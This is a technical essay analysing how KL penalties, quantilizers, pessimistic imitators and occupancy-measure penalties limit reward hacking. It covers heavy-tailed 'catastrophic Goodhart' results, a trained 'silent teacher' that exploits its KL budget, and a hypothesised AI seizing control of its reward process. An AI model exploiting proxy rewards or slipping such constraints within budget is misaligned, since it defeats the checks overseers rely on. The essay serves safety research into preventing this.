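Suppose the base policy causes some event once in a million plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a density ratio of at most 100, so it causes the event at most 0.01% of the time. Its KL divergence is at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, since an average cannot exceed the largest value. But a system limited only by a KL budget of 4.61 nats can cause the event with any probability x that satisfies

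x × ln(x / 0.000001) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − x) / 0.999999) ≤ 4.61

At x = 0.38, the left side is about 0.38 × 12.85 − 0.62 × 0.48 ≈ 4.88 − 0.30 = 4.58. The budget therefore allows the event about 38% of the time, nearly four thousand times as often as the quantilizer does.

Making the event rarer under the base policy hardly helps, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of its base probability. If that probability were one in 10⁶⁰, the same budget would still allow the event about 3.4% of the time. Tightening the budget does work, but it also severely limits desirable changes in behavior. Holding the one-in-a-million event to 0.01% would require a budget of about 0.00036 nats, which would let a desirable behavior with a base probability of 10% rise only to about 10.8%.

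Developers often measure KL divergence per token (a word or piece of a word), which can make it look smaller than it is. The divergence adds up over a response, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. That is enough to raise the probability of an event from one in a million under the base policy to about 76%.

A fixed β does cap the density ratio if the scores are bounded. Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1. Then exp(s(a)/β) is at most exp(1/β), and Z is at least 1 because it averages numbers that are all at least 1. It follows that

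π\*(a) / D(a) ≤ exp(1/β)

With β = 0.217, the cap is 100, and the hidden-cost bound is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. By Taylor's optimality result, the quantilizer's average score is at least as high. If scores span a range R instead, the cap is exp(R/β).

This guarantee disappears if the developers adjust β to reach a target divergence. Suppose the one-in-a-million event scores 1 and everything else scores 0. To reach 4.61 nats, the developers would have to lower β to about 0.075. This raises the cap to above 600,000, and the event again happens 38% of the time.

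### Enormous scores at almost no KL cost

When scores have no upper limit, the outcome depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−kx) for every positive k, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are an example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

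Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of the threshold. Those scores all exceed t, so they add roughly c or more to the average. The KL cost is about

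(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / base probability of exceeding t]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the expression shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c.

The following table applies this recipe with c = 100 to three distributions of scores.

| Base probability of a score above t | KL cost with t = 1,000 | KL cost with t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 1.7 nats | 0.003 nats |
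| e^(−t) | about 100 nats | about 100 nats |
| Standard normal | about 50,000 nats | about 50 million nats |

In the heavy-tailed case with the higher threshold, the system behaves normally in all but one response in ten thousand, and that one scores over a million.

For light-tailed scores, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL budget limits the average score, and that the possible gain shrinks to zero as the budget does. For normally distributed scores, the largest possible gain from a budget of K nats is √(2K) standard deviations, or about three for 4.61 nats.

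A third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, which choose one token at a time. Because the reward depends only on the finished text, some policy can reproduce the reweighted distribution over whole responses, and its average divergence per token is no larger than the divergence between that distribution and the base policy's. If errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed while the true value is light-tailed, there are policies whose proxy scores grow without limit while their KL divergence from the base policy shrinks to zero. The small divergence keeps their true value close to the base policy's or below it. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

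In that scenario, the system becomes no more useful than the base policy, but not much worse either. But if harm is heavy-tailed too, the first theorem applies to harm as well as to scores, so a policy with almost no KL divergence can have unlimited expected harm. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm still holds.

The theorems prove that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both grow. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget, because once the score is very high, the system can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere. They also note that a language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its scores cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The results still matter if the scores follow a heavy-tailed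 pattern up to very large values.

### When light tails are enough, and when they aren't

The fourth theorem gives the encouraging result that if true value and error are both light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as β falls to zero. Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion that the error must also be independent of true value, a condition missing from the formal statement. The printed proof is circular because it assumes its conclusion, that the average true value becomes infinite.

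If value and error are independent, and their distributions are normal or have tails light enough to keep Z finite at every β, the optimal policy has the same distribution of true value as it would with a perfect score at the same β. This is because the weight exp((value + error)/β) splits into one factor for value and one for error, and the factor for error doesn't affect the distribution of true value. For example, if value and error both have a standard normal distribution and β = 0.5, the optimal policy gains 2 in true value and 2 in error, at a KL divergence of 4 nats from the base policy. With a perfect score, the optimal policy at the same divergence would gain about 2.8 in true value. The error therefore uses up part of the KL divergence but does no other harm.

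Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably fails in practice, and they give an example to show how much this matters. True value has a standard normal distribution. The score is exact except when true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true value, and its tails are light. But extreme scores now come almost entirely from middling responses with lucky errors, because errors vary more widely than true value does. As selection becomes stronger, average true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, and this happens both when β falls and when the system accepts only scores above a rising threshold. (Their footnote, which considers the threshold, gives the limit as 0, but high scores still favor the upper end of the interval.)

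Reward models often show this pattern. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score responses to mathematics and programming problems. They had 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, best-of-N then improves at first and later gets worse, and its accuracy eventually falls to zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about

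N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

The same assumptions give a similar curve for KL regularization. The penalty changes the odds of a correct response by a factor of

exp[(difference in means)/β − (difference in variances)/(2β²)]

Suppose half the base policy's responses are correct, correct responses score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for incorrect ones. The share of correct responses peaks at 60% when β = 1.25. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.625 brings the share back to 50%, and at β = 0.25 it falls to 0.25%. By the best-of-N formula, the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct score at about seven draws.

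*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves related results for best-of-N when true values are bounded. If the error is independent of true value and normally distributed, performance keeps improving toward the best possible value as N grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, extreme scores eventually become uninformative, and performance returns to the base policy's average. If the error is normal but varies most for the worst responses, best-of-N with a large N can do worse than picking a response at random.

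### Measurements of reward-model tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models. The scores from the first, based on Pythia 1.4B, looked roughly normally distributed on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The second, Starling 7B-alpha, gave ambiguous results on random tokens. They also tested it on 16,000 sequences generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a base policy would produce, and those scores were approximately normally distributed.

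Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so the researchers also used an optimization method to search for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33, and the logarithm of its probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.01 × 2.57 ≈ 0.026, while its KL divergence from Llama would be about 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6) ≈ 13.4 nats. This sequence therefore doesn't offer the enormous gain for little KL divergence that the heavy-tailed theorem describes. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

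Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that a truncated normal distribution closely fits the upper tail of scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model. The published example uses 5,000 samples for each of two partial solutions to one mathematics problem, which is too narrow to support a general claim well.

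Tail measurements are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) applied a standard analysis to a classifier's toxicity scores, and all four language models tested appeared to have heavy tails. The scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, and the apparent heavy tails disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to log-odds. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the shape of the tail, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was about a thirtieth as large.

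The shape of the score distribution may also reveal little, because it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring responses are correct. Gui and colleagues checked this for 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than average. In one of the six, a Starling 7B model's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points when N increased from 1 to 32, although Kwa and colleagues had found no clear heavy tail in a reward model from the same family. A statistic based only on the spread of the highest scores predicted such failures worse than chance. The data contained just 32 responses per prompt, so they can't reveal exploits as rare as those in the running example.

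Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does, although the penalty does seem to help in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that RLHF without regularization usually improved only modestly on the starting model, while a KL penalty worked "decently well". A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still lists the conditions under which optimizing a proxy remains safe among the field's most important open problems.

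### Stricter penalties and pessimistic scores

A family of measures called *Rényi divergences* connects KL regularization with a cap on the density ratio. The divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

ln(average of (density ratio)^(α − 1) over the system's actions) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Higher orders give large ratios more weight. Order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared divergence. If the divergence is limited to ln 100, the one-in-a-million event can happen up to 38% of the time at order 1, about 1% at order 2 and 0.01% at infinite order.

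Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a budget of any order above 1 limits the average score even for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. They also trained a small language model on scores whose size they had raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power to make them heavy-tailed. As training continued, the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and leveled off with penalties of order 2 to 10.

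Raising scores to a power in this way doesn't change their order, so it would have no effect on best-of-N or on a quantilizer. The collapse in this experiment came from the size of the scores alone. The comparison between penalties is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 for every penalty. A higher-order divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so at the same β it restrains the system more. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary reward models are heavy-tailed, but they saw the same contrast when they trained a model to attack an unmodified reward model with meaningless text.

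Pessimism about uncertain scores is an option here too, as it is for best-of-N. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic score that suits the KL objective:

−β × ln(average of exp(−score/β) over the possible scores)

Suppose a designer in the running example thinks there is a 1% chance that an exploiting plan is worth −100 and a 99% chance that it is worth 10. At β = 5, the plan's pessimistic score is about −77, so the system almost never chooses it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which KL regularization greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but a model trained on pessimistic scores did better without the regularization.

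### Are prediction errors more likely to have heavy tails?

All of the tail measurements above are of learned reward models, which are part of the goal specification. They provide no evidence on whether a world model's prediction errors are more or less likely to be heavy-tailed.

Prediction errors could plausibly become heavy-tailed by compounding. If each step of a long prediction multiplies the accumulated error by a random factor, the error tends toward a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. A planner that predicts the growth of an investment could make such errors. But the world model affects the proxy score only through the specification. If the specification gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, even an absurd prediction can't score above 1, so the error it causes in the score can't exceed 1 either.

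Under KL regularization with a bounded specification and a fixed β, the cap of exp(1/β) therefore protects against both kinds of error. It limits how often the system chooses a harmful plan, but not how much harm the plan does. The bound can also be a specification error itself. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system rewarded for profit. If its designers clip the reward to a fixed range, the system has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

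## When the base policy is itself a learned prediction

KL regularization limits how far a system moves from its base policy, but the base policy is usually a language model, which only predicts what people would write. If those predictions are wrong, staying close to the model does not ensure that the system acts as people would. A mistaken base distribution undermines a quantilizer's bound in a similar way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, examines how an optimizer can exploit such errors. Because the errors are in the defense itself, predicting the effects of plans more accurately would not remove them.

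### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose a person has two possible actions and never takes the second. An imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is

1 × ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats

so this looks like excellent imitation. A system that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it. But the system's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does what the person never does. The same construction works for any tolerance ε up to 1, however small, if the imitator takes the second action with probability ε/2. The person and the system are then both within ε of the imitator, yet the system is infinitely far from the person.

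Training penalizes an imitator for giving too little probability to what people did, so with enough data the divergence of people from the imitator becomes small. Safety, however, depends on a divergence in the other direction, that of the system from people. Training barely penalizes an imitator for leaving a little probability on things nobody does, but an optimizer can make those things much more likely. In the example, a system could take the second action every time with a divergence from the imitator of ln(1/0.005) ≈ 5.3 nats.

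### Switching behavior for a one-time cost

The paper's main theorem is about an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, a prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly. The imitator takes a weighted average of the predictions of every program that might describe the demonstrators. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight, and programs gain weight when they predict the demonstrators' actions well.

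The proof shows that when an event E happens for the first time, the imitator must assign some probability to the demonstrators becoming optimizers at that moment.

1. Take any program that might describe the demonstrators. Write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with a nearly maximal proxy score and follows it.
2. The variant needs Δ extra bits of code, to describe E and the score and to run the search. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
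3. Before E, the two programs made identical predictions. Their relative weights are therefore unchanged, however much data the imitator has seen.
4. The same is true of every program, so the variants together hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it.

The logarithm of the density ratio is then at most Δ × ln 2 for every sequence, and so is its average:

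KL divergence of the high-scoring policy from the imitator ≤ Δ × ln 2 nats

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead, which with natural logarithms gives a looser limit than the proof does.)

This limits the total penalty over the rest of the system's life, not the penalty per action. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the total would be at most 693 nats, or an average of 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions. The limit is the same however strange the high-scoring behavior would seem to the demonstrators. A system that didn't need to act soon could even imitate the base policy without penalty until something new happened, then use its whole budget on the switch.

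Part of Δ depends on the history. The search needs a threshold for deciding when a policy scores high enough, and this threshold is the target score multiplied by the probability of the history so far. Rounding it down to eleven binary digits loses at most about 0.1% of the achievable score. The program then needs only those digits and the threshold's order of magnitude.

The theorem shows that nearly maximal scores can be available under a KL limit, but whether they are harmful depends on which strategies earn them. The researchers have in mind a system that could permanently secure maximal reward by taking control of the process that sets its reward and preventing people from interfering. If only strategies like this earn nearly maximal reward, a limit that allows such reward also allows these strategies. The theorem does not estimate Δ for any real system, so a developer cannot use it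 to choose a safe KL budget.

### Why more training data barely helps

More data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the argument requires only one new event with a short description. Data can make a switch more complex only by using up the simple events. The researchers compare the simplest new event in a person's second month of life with the simplest one in their last month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including log log log t, where t is the length of the history.

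Their proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a future time step that is simple to describe. That step may be extremely far off, but nearer ones can have short descriptions too. The next power of two always arrives by the time the history has doubled in length, and it can be identified by its exponent. After a million steps the next one is 2²⁰, and after a trillion it is 2⁴⁰. Writing 40 in binary takes one more digit than writing 20, so a millionfold increase in data adds only about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the description of this switch.

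Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make things worse. A total variation budget lets the system move a fixed amount of probability to any action, and the paper proves that only actions with the highest expected score gain probability, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrators. In the running example, a 1% budget would move 1% of the probability from ordinary plans to exploiting ones and cut the average true value from 1.097 to 0.09. A finite KL budget at least rules out any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

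### The silent teacher

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The task was a written conversation in which the system in training played a teacher and Mixtral played a student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier rated its positivity from 0 to 1, and that rating was the system's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher's lines.

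A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the system found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the system from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a policy network with a fixed KL budget for the whole episode and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They ran three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the system had learned too little.

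With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The silence used most of its nats at the start. Once the transcript contained a few silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none. The system also used some nats to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but the system used nearly all of them to move toward silence.

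The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens without changing the total budgets, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Developers who track divergence per token would have expected the teacher to behave more normally.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the system with the larger budget, counting the base model's budget as zero. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

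| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

These results show that a system can do badly within a small KL budget, but they do not by themselves show that errors in Mixtral's imitation were to blame. To support that claim, the researchers point out that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher's behavior is further from that of people than from Mixtral's. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure how often such conversations occur, and web text may contain blank or broken transcripts.

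They also say that the experiment leaves one step of their argument untested. The theory predicts that high-scoring behavior will be simple because a short program can search for it, but silence is simple whether or not it scores well. Mixtral is also not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and the researchers consider current systems too weak to show the theorized failure exactly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and no independent replication seems to have followed.

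A result in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) suggests another reason why simple behavior may incur only a small regularization penalty. Suppose a learner cannot tell n situations apart, and each has its own correct action. In every situation, the demonstrator takes the correct action with probability 1 − p and the same easy action with probability p. The best-fitting learner gives the easy action probability p, but each correct action only (1 − p)/n. With n = 100 and p = 1%, both are about 1%. A system regularized toward this learner would incur a penalty of about 4.6 nats for either action, although the demonstrator takes the correct one 99% of the time.

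In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a classifier. The reader suggested requiring conversations to look normal both token by token and in summary. But summarizing both policies' conversations with the same procedure cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so a limit on the full text already limits the summaries. The extra check would help only with a separate, more accurate model of normal summaries.

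### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's proposed repair is the cautious imitator mentioned earlier, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed for situations where mistakes cannot be undone. It adapts an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which applied pessimism to world models. At each step, the imitator does the following:

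1. Rank the candidate models of the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Use the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator in the running example keeps two models. One is accurate, and the other is the flawed imitator described earlier, which produces exploiting plans 1% of the time.

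| Kind of plan | Accurate model | Flawed model | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Good | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Exploiting, both kinds | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.9% |

KL regularization with β = 5 gives an average true value of −4.3 when the base policy is the flawed model. Using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy instead raises the average to 0.70, the same as with the accurate model, even if the system never asks for help.

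The proof of the general result is short. Write μ(a) for the true demonstrator's probability of a sequence of actions and ν(a) for the pessimistic imitator's. If the true model is always among those kept, ν(a) is never larger than μ(a). For any policy π, therefore,

(KL divergence of π from ν) − (KL divergence of π from μ) = Σ π(a) × ln(μ(a)/ν(a)) ≥ 0

because none of the logarithms is negative. Any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is thus within b nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and a policy that does it has infinite divergence. In a weighted average, a single strange hypothesis can keep an action possible, but here one model that gives the action zero probability is enough to exclude it.

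The true model is kept at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million, setting α to one in a hundred million limits the risk of dropping the true model to at most 1%.

The repair makes the limit only as strict as one relative to the real demonstrator. A KL budget can still let a very rare event become common.

### What the repair costs

The imitator has to ask for help whenever the models disagree. Cohen and colleagues proved that the sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities over all time has a finite expected value. The probability of asking therefore tends to zero, although the imitator may still make infinitely many requests.

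In their toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It has 531,441 candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or for roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client left. With equal starting weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem does not explain why the imitator asked so rarely.

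Other work reaches similar conclusions under different assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns between similar states. The number of requests and the total shortfall in reward both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are permanent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act when its inputs look unfamiliar.

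The guarantee for the pessimistic imitator also requires one of the candidate models to match the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They hope that the imitator will still be safe if the closest candidate rarely does anything harmful, but they have not proved it.

Another concern is that the approach limits capability. One reader in the online discussion objected that it stops working when people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. A second reader noted that people can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. The four researchers expect their approach to allow somewhat superhuman performance, but accept that it could limit how far a system surpasses people.

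### Attempts at a practical version

Nobody can yet build the pessimistic imitator for a large language model, because it is hard to find every model that the data leave plausible, though finding the lowest probability among a few given models is easy. The researchers suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward this, but where catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. If every model in an ensemble has learned from the same text that silence follows silence, the lowest probability they assign to silence will still be high enough to allow the silent teacher.

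*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a practical method for combining a fixed set of models. The method draws a response from a randomly chosen model, then accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average over all the models. After R rejected draws, the system declines to answer. With s = 1 and R = 1, the probability of returning each response is exactly the lowest that any model assigns to it, as in the pessimistic imitator. In general, the chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and the method doesn't require knowing which models those are.

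They tested the method with s = 2 on three image sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It returned no image 37% of the time when allowed one attempt, but always returned one when allowed four. The test was deliberately easy, because the source that hid the number gave all its probability to a single image that the other sources were very unlikely to produce.

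Language models are harder to combine because even harmless ones may give very different probabilities to the same long response. If a token-by-token version of the pessimistic imitator had only 1% of its probability left over for asking for help at each token, it would finish a thousand-token response without asking in only about one of every 23,000 attempts.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu et al., 2026) gives a way to sample approximately from several kinds of ensemble, including one based on the lowest probability that any model assigns to each output. The method rescales these lowest probabilities to add up to 1, which leaves none for asking for help and loosens the KL guarantee. If they add up to Z before rescaling, a policy within b nats of the rescaled ensemble may be as far as b + ln(1/Z) nats from the demonstrator, even if one of the models matches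 the demonstrator exactly. With Z = 1%, rescaling adds 4.6 nats to the bound.

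## Limiting drift in the states reached, not only in the actions taken

A system can act almost like its base policy at every step and still end up in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, illustrates this with a simulated diabetes patient. A controller chooses the insulin doses, and its proxy reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The trained controller tends to give only slightly less insulin per dose than the base policy, but the effect builds up, and the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

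They address this by penalizing differences between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state or takes each action there. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, an earlier workshop paper, proposed this because some actions affect the state far more than others.

### Small changes over many steps

Suppose a system starts in a good state and can leave it for a bad one, with no way back. At each step, the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving and the system has a 2% chance. At γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time spent in the good state is about a half under the base policy and a third under the system, although the KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.004 nats. If the horizon is ten times longer and both probabilities are ten times smaller, the shares stay about the same, but the divergence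 falls to 0.0004 nats.

This is a simplified version of an example from Laidlaw and colleagues. They use theirs to prove that for almost any penalty on the average difference in action probabilities per step, there is a task in which some policy does better than the base policy on the penalized objective but has a lower true reward.

The theorem covers penalties fixed before the task's horizon is chosen, so it doesn't rule out penalties that grow with the horizon. One such penalty adds up the KL divergences of the actions over an episode, discounting later steps. For a language model writing text, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that this sum equals the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. In other environments the sum is an upper bound on that divergence, since merging several paths into one state can't increase it.

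### Correlated proxies

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary situations. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. A learned reward model that is accurate on ordinary behavior also meets this definition. If its mean squared error there is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

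Their guarantee uses the *chi-squared divergence*, written χ². This is the average occupancy ratio over the system's own behavior, minus 1. The system must never visit a state-action pair that the base policy never visits. Writing σ for a reward's standard deviation under the base policy, and measuring both gains relative to the base policy,

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

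The proof uses the standard inequality that switching from the base policy to the system can change the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the base policy. The last term comes from applying this inequality to the standardized proxy reward minus r times the standardized true reward, which has a variance of 1 − r².

The system can maximize the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²), so the penalty is larger when the correlation r is weaker.

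The running example doesn't satisfy the definition. If each plan counts as a single step, the correlation between proxy score and true value is about −0.25, because the exploiting plans are rare but extreme. If they were a hundred times rarer, with good plans making up the difference, r would be 0.86. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then have a χ² of 9, and its true value would exceed the base policy's by at least

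(0.68 / 0.86) × (1.80 / 0.60 − 0.51 × 3) ≈ 1.16

The actual gain would be 1.79.

Estimating r is risky for the same reason. A small sample from the original example often contains no plan that exploits the proxy. The proxy then matches the true value perfectly in the sample, so the estimate of r is 1 and the formula for λ gives no penalty.

Zixuan Liu, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng strengthened the bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by working out the worst true reward consistent with a given r. Writing P for proxy gain / σ_proxy, their result is

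true gain / σ_true ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

In the modified running example, this raises the guaranteed gain from 1.16 to 1.71. But both bounds are positive exactly when P is greater than √(1 − r²) × √χ², so the new bound guarantees a larger gain for the same policies without covering any others. P can never exceed √χ², so with r = 0.5, a policy needs at least 87% of the largest proxy gain possible for its amount of drift for either bound to be positive. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a task in which some policy improves both rewards but their bound isn't positive for any policy.

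### Why chi-squared is stricter about rare actions

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the occupancy ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. A state-action pair that the system visits a thousand times as often as the base policy therefore has a weight of 6.9 in the KL average and 1,000 in the χ² average. A system within the earlier KL budget of 4.61 nats could cause a one-in-a-million event about 38% of the time, which gives a χ² of about 144,000.

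### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on five tasks in which optimizing the proxy alone gave worse results than the base policy.

- In the traffic task, automated cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward favors short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, a car learned to stop on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but trapped everyone behind it.
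- In the pandemic task, the system sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- The glucose task is the insulin example above.
- In the tomato task, a robot waters plants in a small grid world. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.
- In the chatbot task, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

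The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. "Occupancy" here means visits to state-action pairs.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
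| Action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action-level χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

In the glucose task, action-level penalties prevented the disaster but gave no improvement on the base policy. The occupancy χ² penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Nearly all of this came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, since occupancy KL did almost as well. In the tomato task, the choice of χ² mattered more. (The policy trained on the true reward scored lower there than the one with the χ² penalty, so that row is not a strict upper limit.)

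The pandemic results are weaker. Occupancy χ² closed only 11% of the gap, and the best method, a KL penalty on states alone, closed 21%.

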